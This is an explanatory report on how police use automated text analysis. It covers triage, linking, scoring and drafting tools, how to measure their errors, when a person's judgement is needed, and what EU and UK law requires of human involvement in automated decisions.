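# Keeping investigators' judgement in police use of automated text analysis

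## What police text analysis tools produce and where people check it

Text analytics is software that searches, compares, scores, summarises or drafts written material. Police use it on emergency call logs, officers' reports, witness statements, online advertisements, messages on seized phones, and software transcripts of recorded calls and interviews. They use it mainly because they have so much material to review. In a 2025 survey by Cellebrite, which sells tools for extracting data from phones, nearly 70% of investigators said they lacked the time to review all the digital data in their cases, according to Axios' *AI is reshaping police detective work, starting with cold cases* (2026). Cellebrite has a commercial interest in that answer, but police chiefs describe the same backlog.

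Most of what the software produces is at best a lead, meaning information that justifies further inquiry but does not prove anything. Somebody has to check whether the lead is useful, and how they can do that depends on what the tool produced and when in the investigation it was used.

### From the first report to court

Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, divide the criminal process in England and Wales into eight stages, from community policing and intelligence through investigation, charging and trial to sentencing, prison and probation. They list 15 tasks for which police could be using a language model (software trained on vast amounts of text to produce more of it) within five years. All 15 fall in the first four stages, up to the decision to charge. An invented case shows where police would use such tools.

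A woman calls the police because someone is sending her threats from several anonymous accounts, and a control-room operator types a log of the call. The force must then triage the log, which means ranking or filtering it alongside other material to decide what staff examine first, or at all. A predictive tool, which scores how likely a text is to involve a given crime or risk, might move her log up the queue or leave it near the bottom.

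An analyst then wants to know whether one person runs all the accounts. A linking tool compares the spelling, punctuation and turns of phrase in the messages and suggests that two of the accounts share an author. Inferring authorship from writing style is called authorship attribution, and police have tried similar software on escort advertisements in trafficking inquiries. One of the two accounts has a phone number, so the suggested link gives the detectives a suspect.

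During the inquiry that follows, detectives seize the suspect's phone under a warrant and interview the woman. Software can search the phone's messages, translate them, transcribe the interview and draft her witness statement from the transcript. An officer then prepares a case summary for the charging decision, and a generative tool, which uses a language model to write new text, may draft that too. The police decide the charge in less serious cases, and the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) decides in more serious ones. The CPS first asks whether the evidence that a court would admit and could rely on makes a conviction realistically likely, and then whether prosecuting would serve the public interest.

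Often there is no trial to expose earlier mistakes. Calder and colleagues cite official figures that 73% of cases in the magistrates' courts and 61% in the Crown Court end in a guilty plea. The prosecution can then base what it tells the sentencing court on the police summary, and details from the summary can pass into later assessments of the offender's risk, prison category and parole. A sentence that software invented at the interview stage could therefore reach those assessments without a lawyer ever cross-examining a witness about it.

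### Links, scores and new text

A research project led by Northumbria University has mapped 70 AI tools in the criminal justice system of England and Wales. Statewatch's *England and Wales growing gap between power and regulation of police AI* reports that 41 of them can analyse material, 19 can combine inputs to enrich or predict, and 28 can generate new content. The counts overlap because one tool may do several of these things. For someone who has to check the results, it is more useful to sort the tools by whether they produce a proposed link, a score or a newly written text.

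A proposed link is a claim that two items belong together. To check it, the reviewer needs to see both items in full, the features they share, and how often unrelated items share those features, which is easy to leave out. An odd misspelling in two messages is good evidence of a link if hardly anyone else makes it, but not if it is local slang. GovTech's *Can a New AI-Powered Platform Help Police Close Cases?* gives an example from the founder of Longeye, a company discussed below. Police in San Mateo County, California, suspected a connection between two robberies about an hour's drive apart. The software searched roughly 300,000 records from phone masts and found seven devices that had appeared at both places. Four had links to telemarketing companies. The other three communicated only with one another, which is far more interesting. Telling the two groups apart took information about whose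 phones they were and whom they contacted, because all seven had matched in the same way.

A score, or a label made by cutting scores into categories, is a judgement about one text, such as that a log probably involves a person in mental distress. To check it, a reviewer has to read the text and compare it with a written definition of what the tool is meant to detect. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, ran a language model over 2,977 incident logs from a UK force, looking for signs of mental ill health, substance misuse, alcohol dependence and homelessness. The model wrongly labelled hotel stays as homelessness and hospital visits as mental ill health. Reviewers can catch such errors only by reading the log. Relins and Birks also ran the model five times on every passage and found that the label sometimes changed between "none" and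 "strong" from one run to the next. A user who ran it once would have seen one label, with no sign that it could vary.

New text is the hardest of the three to check, because a summary can omit things as well as add or distort them. Reading each sentence of the draft against the source will show what the software added or distorted. To find what it left out, the reviewer has to work through the source and check that the draft covers it, which takes about as long as doing the job without the tool. Ian Adams, a former police officer who now studies police technology at the University of South Carolina, calls this a "quiet structural problem of omission". In The Record's *Law enforcement is using AI to synthesize evidence*, he argues that the savings vendors promise never fully materialise, because nobody can safely cut the checking short.

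### Counting a tool's errors

To measure how often a tool is wrong, someone has to check its output against ground truth, which means independently established facts. In an invented example, a police force runs a predictive tool over 1,000 reports, and thorough inquiries later establish which of them involved the crime in question.

| | Crime present | Crime absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the tool | 40 | 95 | 135 |
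| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of all reports in which the crime is present, is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool flags: 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves alone: 855 of 950, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged reports that are true cases, and here it is only 40 of 135, about 30%. Seven flags in ten are false, although the tool looks respectable on the other two measures, because there are nineteen non-cases for every case and even a small error rate among them produces a lot of flags. In general,

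precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)].

With the same sensitivity and specificity but a base rate of 0.5%, precision falls below 4%. A tool that worked well on a specialist unit's files may therefore overwhelm a general control room with false alarms.

Overall accuracy, the figure a brochure is most likely to quote, doesn't show most of this. The tool in the table classifies 895 of 1,000 reports correctly, but one that never flagged anything would classify 950 correctly.

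The share of unflagged reports that are correct can mislead in a similar way. In the table, 855 of the 865 unflagged reports are correct, nearly 99%, but the tool has still missed one true case in five. In Relins and Birks's study, a human reviewer agreed with more than 96% of the model's "no evidence" labels for each of the four vulnerabilities. That is a good result for mental ill health, which they estimate appears in about 23% of incidents. For homelessness, at about 3%, a program that labelled every incident "no evidence" would do roughly as well. The positive labels were much less reliable. The model found some sign of substance misuse in 12.8% of incidents, but correcting for errors found in the human review lowered the estimate to 5.0%. The corrected totals may be useful for planning services. They advise against using the labels to triage or flag individual people, because a correction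 that works on average cannot show which labels are wrong.

Reliable records to check a model against can be hard to find. The same force's control-room staff had marked 358 of the logs for mental ill health. The model found no evidence of it in 121 of these, but found strong evidence in 220 unmarked logs. When the researchers read a selection, they found marks on prank calls and dropped calls, and specific conditions mentioned in unmarked logs. Staff may have based some marks on information in other systems, and busy operators probably applied them unevenly. Agreement with the force's marks would therefore have been a poor test of the model, so the researchers used one person's review of 250 passages instead.

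Calder and colleagues point out that written output may have no agreed right answer, since officers can reasonably differ over what makes a good summary. A transcript is easier to check because one can count wrong words against a careful reference version, but the count gives every word equal weight. Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Do the Policing*, report on a workshop where police, officials, academics and companies tested language models on police tasks. One participant observed that the missing 5% of a 95% accurate transcript could be the difference between a confession and something innocuous, while an 80% accurate transcript might lack only the ums and ahs.

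### What it means to have a human in the loop

Vendors and police forces usually answer worries about such errors by promising a human in the loop, meaning that a person must review a tool's output before anyone acts on it. *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (Warren, Ballard and Anderson, 2026) cites a five-level scale of autonomy. At the lowest level the user directs the work and makes every decision, and at the highest the system acts alone, possibly with a user monitoring it. A supervisor who watches software reorder the queue of emergency calls is monitoring in this sense. They may notice a bad decision and reverse it, but only after a caller has already waited.

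An officer who signs off a drafted case summary without opening the interview behind it has met the formal condition that nothing happens until a person clicks "approve", but has not reviewed the summary. A reviewer needs the source material, enough time to read it and the authority to reject the draft, and must also be suited to the task. One participant in the workshop that Ogbonna and colleagues describe asked, "Which human? When are they in the loop?" The officer who conducted an interview may recognise an invented detail at once, while a supervisor who was not in the room would need the recording.

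For Northumbria University's *AI in policing* (2026), researchers interviewed police officers, officials, lawyers and vendors between May 2025 and January 2026. They concluded that the human in the loop often exists in name only. They also warn that people may stop checking a tool as it approaches perfect accuracy, and so miss its rare errors. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

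Careful review also cannot catch what a filtering tool misses if people look only at what it flags, as they typically do. In the table above, an officer could study all 135 flagged reports closely and never open the ten true cases among the other 865. The tool has in effect decided those ten cases alone. An early UK police trial shows how easily this problem can be overlooked. Forensic Capability Network's *Quality Matters hits 100th edition* (2024) reports that, in one test, a model took just over a minute to find three aggressive or emotive phrases in 456 messages, about 21 times faster than an average investigator. That speed is useful, but it does not show whether the model missed any other such phrases.

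### Case-file assistants in 2026

Of the 70 tools on the Northumbria map, 27 were live by June 2026 and around 34 were on trial. That month the government launched PoliceAI, a national centre with £75 million over three years to spread AI to all 43 forces in England and Wales, according to Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* (2026). Evidence of the tools' benefits is limited. Forces have mostly measured time and cost savings themselves, with positive results, and the College of Policing's *Review and process evaluation of AI digital investigation tools* (2026) calls for more robust evaluation of what the tools achieve.

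Many of the newest products are case-file assistants, which let a detective load everything in a case into one workspace and ask questions about it. A typical example is Longeye, made by a San Francisco company of the same name. Police upload phone extractions, jail calls, interviews, documents and images, and the software transcribes, translates and searches them and can arrange the results as timelines or maps. The Indiana Lawyer's *Detectives test out a potential crime-fighting partner* reports that Longeye draws only on the files uploaded to that case, links each finding to its original source and keeps an audit trail. A product feature in Police Chief Magazine's *Empowering the Modern Investigator* says that clicking a sentence in a summary opens the line of transcript or document behind it.

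An Oklahoma City detective told the reporters that monitoring murder suspects' jail calls used to take her about 20 hours a week and takes less than five with the software. The police chief of Redmond, Washington, says it searched 60 hours of calls in minutes to confirm key evidence in a cold case, though he told GeekWire that "you still have to corroborate whatever that is". These testimonials don't measure what the software missed.

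The number of users is also less reliable than it looks. Longeye (2026) announced that it had processed 25 million files for 35 agencies in the first three months of the year. In January, Pleasanton Weekly's *Former San Ramon police chief takes new role at AI startup* (2026) had found only one agency, Redmond, actively using Longeye's software. Some of the growth may be real, but the count also includes agencies that were only testing the software, such as the police in El Cajon, California, who had tried it on a single case.

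Restricting the software to uploaded files keeps out stray facts from the internet. A former police chief who now works for Longeye went further and told the Pleasanton paper that the system is "not filling in the gaps with misinformation". Software can still misread what is in the file. In one case Longeye's founder described to GovTech, during a phone call in Spanish, a suspect's priest read a biblical passage about confessing sins, and Longeye flagged the call as a confession. Detectives listened to the 15 seconds in question and moved on. The link to the source worked as intended there, but the mistake was obvious. Amy Kimpel, a law professor who runs an innocence clinic in San Diego, wondered how many investigators would move on from a subtler error, and whether anyone was asking the software for evidence in the suspect's favour. A source link doesn't help with the second question, because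 it can lead only to passages the software has already picked out.

Longeye now produces all three kinds of output. It matched the phones in the San Mateo robberies, it ranks evidence by relevance, and since early 2026 it has drafted warrants, case summaries and affidavits, with citations that the company says investigators can verify before filing. An agency that approved it as a search tool may therefore acquire a generative tool through an update. In Axios' *What AI means for the future of policing*, Longeye's founder advises police to bring to court the moment in the evidence that the chatbot helped them find, rather than the chatbot itself. Courts have had little chance to test this approach because most of the cases in which police have used Longeye are still undecided.

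## Deciding which steps need a person's judgement

A case-file assistant does many tasks, from searching chat logs to suggesting who wrote them. An agency that buys one has to decide for each task whether the software may finish it alone or a person must make the decision, because asking whether the whole product is safe is too broad to be useful.

### Five questions about each task

Deciding whether a step needs a person's judgement starts with what happens when the output is wrong. If software removes a report as a duplicate and the force has kept the original, an analyst can restore it in a minute. Releasing someone who was wrongly arrested doesn't undo a night in a cell. Some errors are hard to reverse because they spread, such as a mistaken "suspect" label that other units copy into their own records before anyone corrects the first one.

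The agency should then ask whether a reviewer can check the output in the time available. A reviewer can compare two advertisements in a few minutes, but checking a summary of 60 hours of calls may take most of 60 hours. If staff will never have that time, the agency should test the step as though the software did it alone.

A reviewer is also more useful if they have information the tool lacks. Odekerken's (2024) doctoral thesis on software for the Dutch police, *Arguing with incomplete information*, gives the example of a man who has paid for a bicycle, waited three days and received only a tracking code. That looks like fraud, unless the officer reading the complaint knows that the postal company is on strike. A reviewer who sees only the text the tool has already scored has no such advantage.

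The fourth question is what a miss costs compared with a false alarm. Suppose a report has probability *p* of being a true case, missing a true case costs *M*, and reviewing a report unnecessarily costs *F*. A review is worthwhile when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

If a force considers a missed death threat 99 times as bad as a wasted review, someone should read every message with more than a 1% chance of being a death threat. The threshold for an arrest is far higher, because a mistake can take away an innocent person's liberty. People have to decide how bad each mistake is, because that is a value judgement. The calculation also needs real probabilities, and a score of 0.3 does not necessarily mean that 30% of the messages with that score are threats.

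Finally, the text may not contain the answer. Escort advertisements can show that the same phone number appears in two cities, but not whether the person advertised is working under threat, since she may have written the advertisement freely or someone may have forced her to. Neither software nor an expert reader can tell which from the text, so somebody has to make inquiries.

Applied to seven common tasks, the questions give roughly these answers:

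| Task | What can go wrong | What a reviewer can check | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing duplicates | A text that differs in some important detail disappears | Both texts, quickly | Software for exact copies, if the force keeps the originals; a person for near matches |
| Searching | Relevant material stays hidden | The results, but not what the search missed | Software searches; a person chooses the method and tests it for misses |
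| Ranking | An urgent report waits, or nobody reads it | The top of the list | Software ranks; a named person sets the cut-off |
| Linking | An unconnected person enters the inquiry | Both texts and how common their shared features are | An analyst |
| Labelling a victim or suspect | The label follows someone through other records | Little, without facts from outside the text | An investigator, after inquiries |
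| Closing a case | Evidence disappears before anyone reopens it | The whole file, slowly | An investigator; software can list what is missing |
| Arresting | Someone loses their liberty | The grounds, if the officer has the underlying facts | An officer |

The details of a task can change which row of the table applies. Two escort advertisements with identical wording may have different dates and cities, which an analyst needs to trace someone's movements, so only the wording is a duplicate. Labels also vary in how easily an officer can check them. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2024) describes a tool being designed at the Dutch police to help officers choose among more than 600 crime types. An officer can check a crime type against a written definition, which is much easier than checking whether a particular person is a victim.

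### The case for letting a formula decide

The table leaves most serious decisions to people, despite a large body of research against doing so. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of a statistical rule. The rule did as well or better in every study, including one that Meehl at first scored in the experts' favour and later accepted he had scored wrongly.

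The oldest comparison comes from criminal justice. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 factors, such as age and previous offences, favoured each of 3,000 Illinois prisoners released on parole. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, extended the comparison to 136 studies of health and human behaviour, including parole violation and violence. They counted one method as better only if the difference was large enough to matter in practice, such as 60% correct against 50%. The formula was better in 64 studies, the two were roughly equal in 64, and the experts were better in eight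 studies that had nothing obvious in common. In most of the studies, the experts had all the information the formula used, and more. Their experience and training made little difference, so a force can't assume that its senior detectives are an exception.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Experts were substantially better in only 6–16% of studies, depending on the analysis. They did worse relative to formulas when the information included interviews, which investigators rely on. If a formula is only as accurate as an expert but costs less, there is still reason to prefer it.

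Grove and Meehl reject the compromise of using both a tool and a person's judgement, because somebody still has to turn the facts about an individual into one prediction. If the tool and the detective disagree, police have to choose between them. Suppose a tool gives the right yes-or-no answer in 80 of 100 cases and a reviewer overrules it in 20. If the reviewer is right in eight of those, the overrides correct eight errors but replace twelve correct answers with wrong ones, and the total falls to 76. Overruling improves accuracy only if the reviewer is right in more than half of the cases they overrule.

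This research does not cover every tool that police now use. Grove and Meehl count a method as mechanical only if its predictions can be reproduced exactly, so a language model whose label changes from one run to the next, as happened in Relins and Birks's study of incident logs, does not qualify. The studies are also about combining facts into a prediction, and people often supplied those facts. In one study of psychiatric treatment, staff rated patients on 30 items, some quite impressionistic, and a formula that added up the ratings predicted the outcome better than the staff did. In the nearest police equivalent, officers would gather and record the facts, and a fixed rule would weigh them.

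### How far the argument applies to policing

To show that a formula beats a detective, researchers need to know what happened in each case, and police often don't know. NL Times' *Cybersecurity* (2023) reports that Dutch police catch a suspect in only about 1% of online fraud cases. Many victims never report the fraud, according to the Dutch police's overview, Politie's *Online fraude in beeld* (2024). Victims of hacking and malware rarely report it either, and NSCR's *Victim of online crime sees little use in reporting to the police* (2020) found that one common reason was the belief that police would do nothing. A tool trained on solved cases therefore learns the patterns in those cases, which may be quite different from the patterns in crime as a whole. If police have recorded some groups more heavily than others, the tool can learn that imbalance too.

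Detectives learn from the same unrepresentative cases, though, and seldom discover which of the people they ruled out were guilty. The gaps in the records weaken the evidence for replacing detectives, but they don't show that detectives' judgement is good. This matters less when deciding whether two reports are duplicates, which anyone can check, than when deciding whether a woman is a trafficking victim, which the force may never find out.

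Another objection is that suspicion must be individual. Before arresting someone, an officer normally needs grounds that concern that person, and belonging to a group with a high average score isn't enough. A defender of formulas can point out that all reasoning from evidence uses generalisations. A detective who finds a changed alibi suspicious, for example, relies on how guilty people tend to behave. But the detective can ask why the alibi changed, while a score leaves out any fact that its designers didn't include. In the previous section's example, seven in ten flagged reports were false alarms. A score can still direct an officer to a message that does provide grounds. The objection therefore supports having people make decisions about suspects, searches and arrests, but has little to do with whether software may sort a queue.

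Someone also has to answer for the decision. Rick Smith, chief executive of Axon, which sells software that drafts police reports, told Fortune (2024) that prosecutors never want an officer in the witness box to say "The AI wrote that, I didn't". An officer who testifies about what they saw must be able to vouch for the account personally. For other tasks, a senior official could answer for adopting a rule without approving each result, much as a chief answers for a staffing policy. Adding a junior reviewer who has no time to check anything makes accountability worse, because that person will get the blame for errors they couldn't have found.

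### Triage is already a decision

Suppose a tool ranks 1,000 reports and staff have time to read only the top 100. Staff decide what to do about those 100, but the tool's ranking alone determines that the other 900 go unread, even if everyone involved calls it decision support.

Suppose also that 50 of the reports are true cases and the tool places 35 of them in the top 100. Staff would find a true case in about one report in three, compared with one in twenty if they had picked reports at random. They would reasonably conclude that the tool works well, although the other 15 cases are among the remaining 900 reports.

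Ranking is still useful, because without it staff would also read only 100 reports and, if they chose them at random, would miss about 45 cases. But a person should choose the cut-off knowing what it leaves out, and should decide whether the remaining reports will wait until tomorrow or never be read. If they wait, the ranking only delays them, which is harmless for an old theft report but could be fatal for a threat.

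Searches can select material in the same way. Dutch police hold more than a billion messages from encrypted phone services that criminals used, according to NL Times' *Intercepted messages helped police intercept 170,000 kg cocaine, dismantle 60 drug labs* (2023), so they can't read everything. Communications of the ACM describes how investigators searched messages from one of those services, Ennetcom, by keyword, expanded the list to more than 100 words after the first round, and then searched twice more. Prosecutors argued that users would write "fruit" or "put to sleep" instead of words like "drugs" and "kill". David Graus, an independent data scientist who examined the process for a court case, had serious doubts about how crudely it selected conversations and the lack of documentation for software that kept changing.

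### The Council on Criminal Justice framework

The Council on Criminal Justice, an American think tank, has turned questions like these into a procedure for agencies, the *AI User Decision Framework* (2026). A task force of police executives, technology developers, civil rights advocates, formerly incarcerated people and others wrote it, and Microsoft is among the funders. The framework has five phases: define the problem and check that the agency is ready, classify the tool, negotiate the contract, try the tool out and introduce it, and keep reassessing it.

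The agency first asks six questions about unacceptable uses, including whether the system makes decisions about liberty with no possibility of substantial human review and whether it impairs someone's right to contest a decision. If any answer is yes, the agency must remove the problem or drop the tool. It then rates the risk and the likely benefit as low or substantial. When both are substantial, the agency may proceed with enhanced safeguards, including validation by independent experts, a pilot of at least six months and a full reassessment every year. When the risk is substantial and the benefit low, it should generally avoid the tool.

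The framework sensibly compares a tool's risks and benefits with those of the agency's current process. A high-stakes setting does not count against a tool that makes fewer mistakes than that process. Agencies should also compare the tool with the best other use of the same money, such as hiring another analyst. The task force's definition of meaningful human oversight adds training, documentation and accountability to the information, time and authority that any reviewer needs.

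The risk rating is of limited use for telling police text tools apart, because nearly all of them process sensitive personal data, and a tool that does so is likely to count as a substantial risk. The task force set this threshold low on purpose, to encourage agencies to use the enhanced safeguards. In practice, most of the choice therefore depends on the benefit rating, for which independent evidence is often missing. The framework also rates whole systems, but an agency with a case-file assistant would learn more by rating its search, linking and drafting functions separately. It should also reassess the product when an update adds a new function, as the framework requires.

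In September 2026 the task force published three worked examples in the Council on Criminal Justice's *Critical Case Studies* (2026). They cover police software that drafts incident reports from body-camera audio, public defenders' use of general-purpose AI tools, and software that classifies prisoners. The examples use hypothetical agencies and do not rate any product. They illustrate how to reason through the framework and how the same technology can raise different questions when the user or purpose changes. They provide no evidence that agencies make better decisions by following the framework.

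### The Dutch fraud intake assistant

Two systems in the Netherlands have run long enough to show how the criteria work in practice. The first handles complaints about online trade fraud, typically a purchase that never arrives. Dutch police receive tens of thousands of these complaints a year, and their old web form left out so much that analysts often had to ask complainants further questions.

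Odekerken's thesis explains how the replacement works. A victim describes the purchase in their own words. The software uses fixed text patterns to pick out facts, such as whether the buyer paid, and the victim corrects any mistakes. The software then applies 43 rules that the developers drew up with police and prosecutors, starting from the definition of fraud in the Dutch criminal code. It asks about missing facts that could still change the outcome, and once no further answer could change it, advises the victim to file a report or suggests another step, such as treating the matter as a civil dispute.

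This handles incomplete text well. A buyer might report that a games console never arrived without mentioning whether they had paid for it, so the software follows up with a question about payment. The developers had first tried to use machine learning to predict the advice directly from the initial description. They gave up partly because that method didn't account for missing facts and couldn't explain its advice well. They also had no reliable examples to train it on, since busy analysts had often not asked all the relevant questions.

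Errors are, in principle, fairly easy to reverse. The *Smart Choice Guide to Online Trading Fraud*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, states that people can always ignore the advice and file a report, and that police process every report regardless. Wrongly encouraging someone to report takes up a little of an analyst's time, but someone wrongly discouraged may give up, and then no analyst will see the case.

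People had used the assistant more than 300,000 times by the time of the thesis. Analysts typically decide without relying on its advice, and they agree with it in about 85% of submitted complaints. Some disagreements arise because the analyst has newer information, for example that police have since identified a web shop as fraudulent. The figure is encouraging, but it measures agreement rather than accuracy, and so few suspects are caught that it is hard to establish whether the assistant or the analyst was right. It also leaves out people who followed the advice not to file a complaint. Police would have to contact some of these people to find victims who were wrongly discouraged.

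The same developers gave people a larger role in a related tool, which helps analysts decide whether a web shop is fraudulent. An analyst must check every recommendation because police take fraudulent shops offline. The tool also lists facts that would change its advice, such as a foreign bank account that only a test payment would reveal, so the analyst has something specific to investigate. Shops that pass can go on a trusted list, which the intake assistant uses when advising victims. One wrong entry could discourage many of a shop's victims from filing reports, so deciding to trust a shop needs as much care as deciding to close one.

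### The Dutch threat-to-life classifier

The other system searches intercepted messages for planned murders, kidnappings and serious assaults. The Netherlands Forensic Institute (NFI), a government laboratory, had it ready in April 2020, when police began receiving live messages from EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with organised criminals. Computer Weekly's *Dutch police used deep learning model to predict threats to life* gives the total as at least 25 million. One person spending five seconds on each message would need about 35,000 hours, or some 20 working years, to read them all, while a planned killing might be days away.

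The NFI first trained the model on web pages and news articles, and then on suspected criminals' messages. It also made a list of signal words, including "sleep" and "dolls", and police officers labelled sentences containing them as threatening or not. After training on tens of thousands of these sentences, the model gives each new message a score from 0 to 1. Detectives read the messages it picks out and decide whether to act. By July 2020 they had warned 22 people that they were in danger.

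Dividing the work this way makes sense because mistakes do different harm at the two steps. A message flagged by mistake wastes a little of a detective's time, so police can accept many such mistakes to avoid missing a murder. A mistaken warning frightens someone and could reveal that police are reading the network. Detectives can also look at earlier messages and at what they know about the sender before deciding whether "sleep" means what they fear. The model has replaced human judgement in choosing which messages to read and supports it in deciding whether to warn someone.

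The model's misses are therefore the main concern. The Algorithm Register's *Threat To Life model* acknowledges that the model can have blind spots and raise false alarms, but gives no rate for either, and the field for an impact assessment is empty. The institute's annual report, NFI (2026), says that its AI is scientifically validated and that the expert using a tool stays in charge and checks its output. Such checks can't find a threat that the model scored too low for anyone to read. According to the trade magazine Security Management, checked results go back into the training data. If those are mostly messages the model had already picked out, retraining may reduce false alarms but do little to reduce misses.

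The number of people warned doesn't show how much the model added. Britain's National Crime Agency did not use the model on the EncroChat material. It relied on keyword searches and its own software, and reported that it had prevented 200 threats to life by the same month. The British and Dutch figures cover different groups of users and may count different things, so they can't show which method was better. Finding out would require running both methods on the same messages, then reading some of the messages that neither selected.

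## What the law requires of human involvement

European and British law protect people against certain decisions made by a machine alone. Whether that protection applies depends on how much a person really took part in the decision, which is harder to establish than whether somebody clicked a button. American federal rules instead apply according to how much the software's output mattered to the decision, but they bind only federal agencies.

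An invented case shows how the rules differ. A predictive tool flags an escort advertisement as a likely sign of trafficking. An analyst approves the flag ten seconds later, which is enough time to read 40 words at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute. That evening, two officers knock at the address linked to the phone number in the advertisement. The woman who answers may be a victim, or she may be working by choice and may now lose her home because the landlord saw the police arrive.

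### The EU's rule on police data

The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 governs how police in the EU use personal data, and each member state has written it into national law. Article 11 requires states to prohibit decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. A state can pass a law allowing such decisions if the law provides safeguards, including at least the right to have a person at the authority intervene. Decisions based on specially protected data also need suitable protective measures. This data includes details of ethnic origin and sex life, both of which often appear in escort advertisements.

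An arrest has a legal effect, but a police visit may not. The force could argue that the visit was an ordinary inquiry, and the woman could answer that losing her home is a significant effect by any standard. It is harder to determine whether the decision was solely automated, because the directive doesn't define "solely".

Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice help fill that gap. In 2023 the court considered SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores lenders used when deciding on loans. It held that producing a score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise companies could escape the rule by having one firm calculate the score and another announce the result. The ruling concerned the EU's general data protection law. The law covering police has similar wording, but a court might not extend the ruling to it. If it did, the tool's flag could count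 as the decision even though an analyst and two officers handled it afterwards.

The other ruling, from 2022, concerned police checks on air passengers. Software compares passengers' booking data with databases and set criteria, and staff must review each match before anyone acts on it. The court noted that in 2018 and 2019, reviews found that at least five in six of the people the software flagged were false matches. It required states to give reviewers clear and precise rules for judging a match and to keep records so that others can check whether the review was lawful. An analyst who approved or rejected results without written criteria would not meet that standard, although the court set it only for passenger data.

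### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the tools as well as the decisions. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned the use of AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling them or assessing their personality. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically, for example to predict their behaviour or movements. The ban doesn't cover a tool that supports a person's assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime.

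Police therefore could not use software that identified people as likely traffickers based on their nationality, age and spending. A tool that matched a phone number in an advertisement to one in an existing trafficking case would start from a verifiable fact. The tool in the example looks for victims, so the ban probably doesn't apply to it.

Annex III of the Act lists "high-risk" uses, which are legal but carry extra duties. Five entries concern law enforcement, and all of them could apply to software that analyses text.

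| Use listed in Annex III | A text tool it would probably cover |
|---|---|
| Assessing someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime | Scoring call logs for the risk of domestic violence |
| Polygraphs and similar tools | Software meant to detect lies in a written statement |
| Evaluating the reliability of evidence | Scoring a witness statement for credibility |
| Assessing someone's risk of offending (not solely by profiling), or their personality or past criminal behaviour | Scoring a suspect's messages for the risk of violence |
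| Profiling people while detecting, investigating or prosecuting crime | Inferring a suspect's habits from seized messages |

A system on the list can be exempt from the high-risk category if it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but never if it profiles people. Software that removes identical advertisements would probably be exempt. A linking tool is harder to classify, because comparing the spelling in two texts may not evaluate anyone, but using the comparison to trace a person's movements does. The tool in the example probably falls under the first or last row.

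Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits and to interpret, disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the Act's term for the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A stricter rule requires two people to separately confirm a result, but it applies only to certain biometric identification systems, such as face recognition, and not to text tools.

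Article 26 requires the police force to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to follow the maker's instructions and to monitor how the system performs. The force must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if it controls them. These duties would not forbid a ten-second approval, but the force would have to explain how someone working at that pace had the support needed to oversee the system.

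The Annex III duties do not bind police yet. The AI Omnibus, which amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The National Law Review reports that it moved the start date for these duties, including those for law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Act as passed in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply. The ban in Article 5 and the directive's rule on automated decisions already apply.

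### The United Kingdom's test of "meaningful" involvement

Britain based its police data rules on the same directive but has since loosened them. Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018, *Law enforcement processing*, originally barred police from taking a significant decision by automated means alone unless a law required or authorised it. From 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that ban with rules that allow police to take many such decisions if they provide safeguards.

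Under the amended *Data Protection Act 2018*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. A decision is significant if it has an adverse legal effect, or a similarly significant adverse effect, on the person it concerns. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling.

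When police make a significant decision this way, they must tell the person affected and let them respond, ask for a human to intervene and contest the result. Police can skip all four steps where necessary to avoid harming an investigation, but a person must then reconsider the decision, with meaningful involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable.

The old ban still applies to significant decisions that use sensitive data, including data on ethnic origin, health and sex life. An escort advertisement very probably contains such data. If the analyst's ten seconds did not amount to meaningful involvement and the decision to visit was significant, the force would need either the woman's explicit consent, which it doesn't have, or a law requiring or authorising the decision. Whether general police powers are enough is open to argument. The exception for investigations wouldn't remove this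 requirement, because it lifts only the four safeguards.

Parliament chose a looser test for the intelligence services. Under *Data protection and privacy*, the part of the 2025 Act that made these changes, a decision by those services counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. The analyst had that opportunity, so her click would be enough under this test. Parliament wrote both tests into the same section, which makes it difficult to argue that an unused chance to intervene is enough for police.

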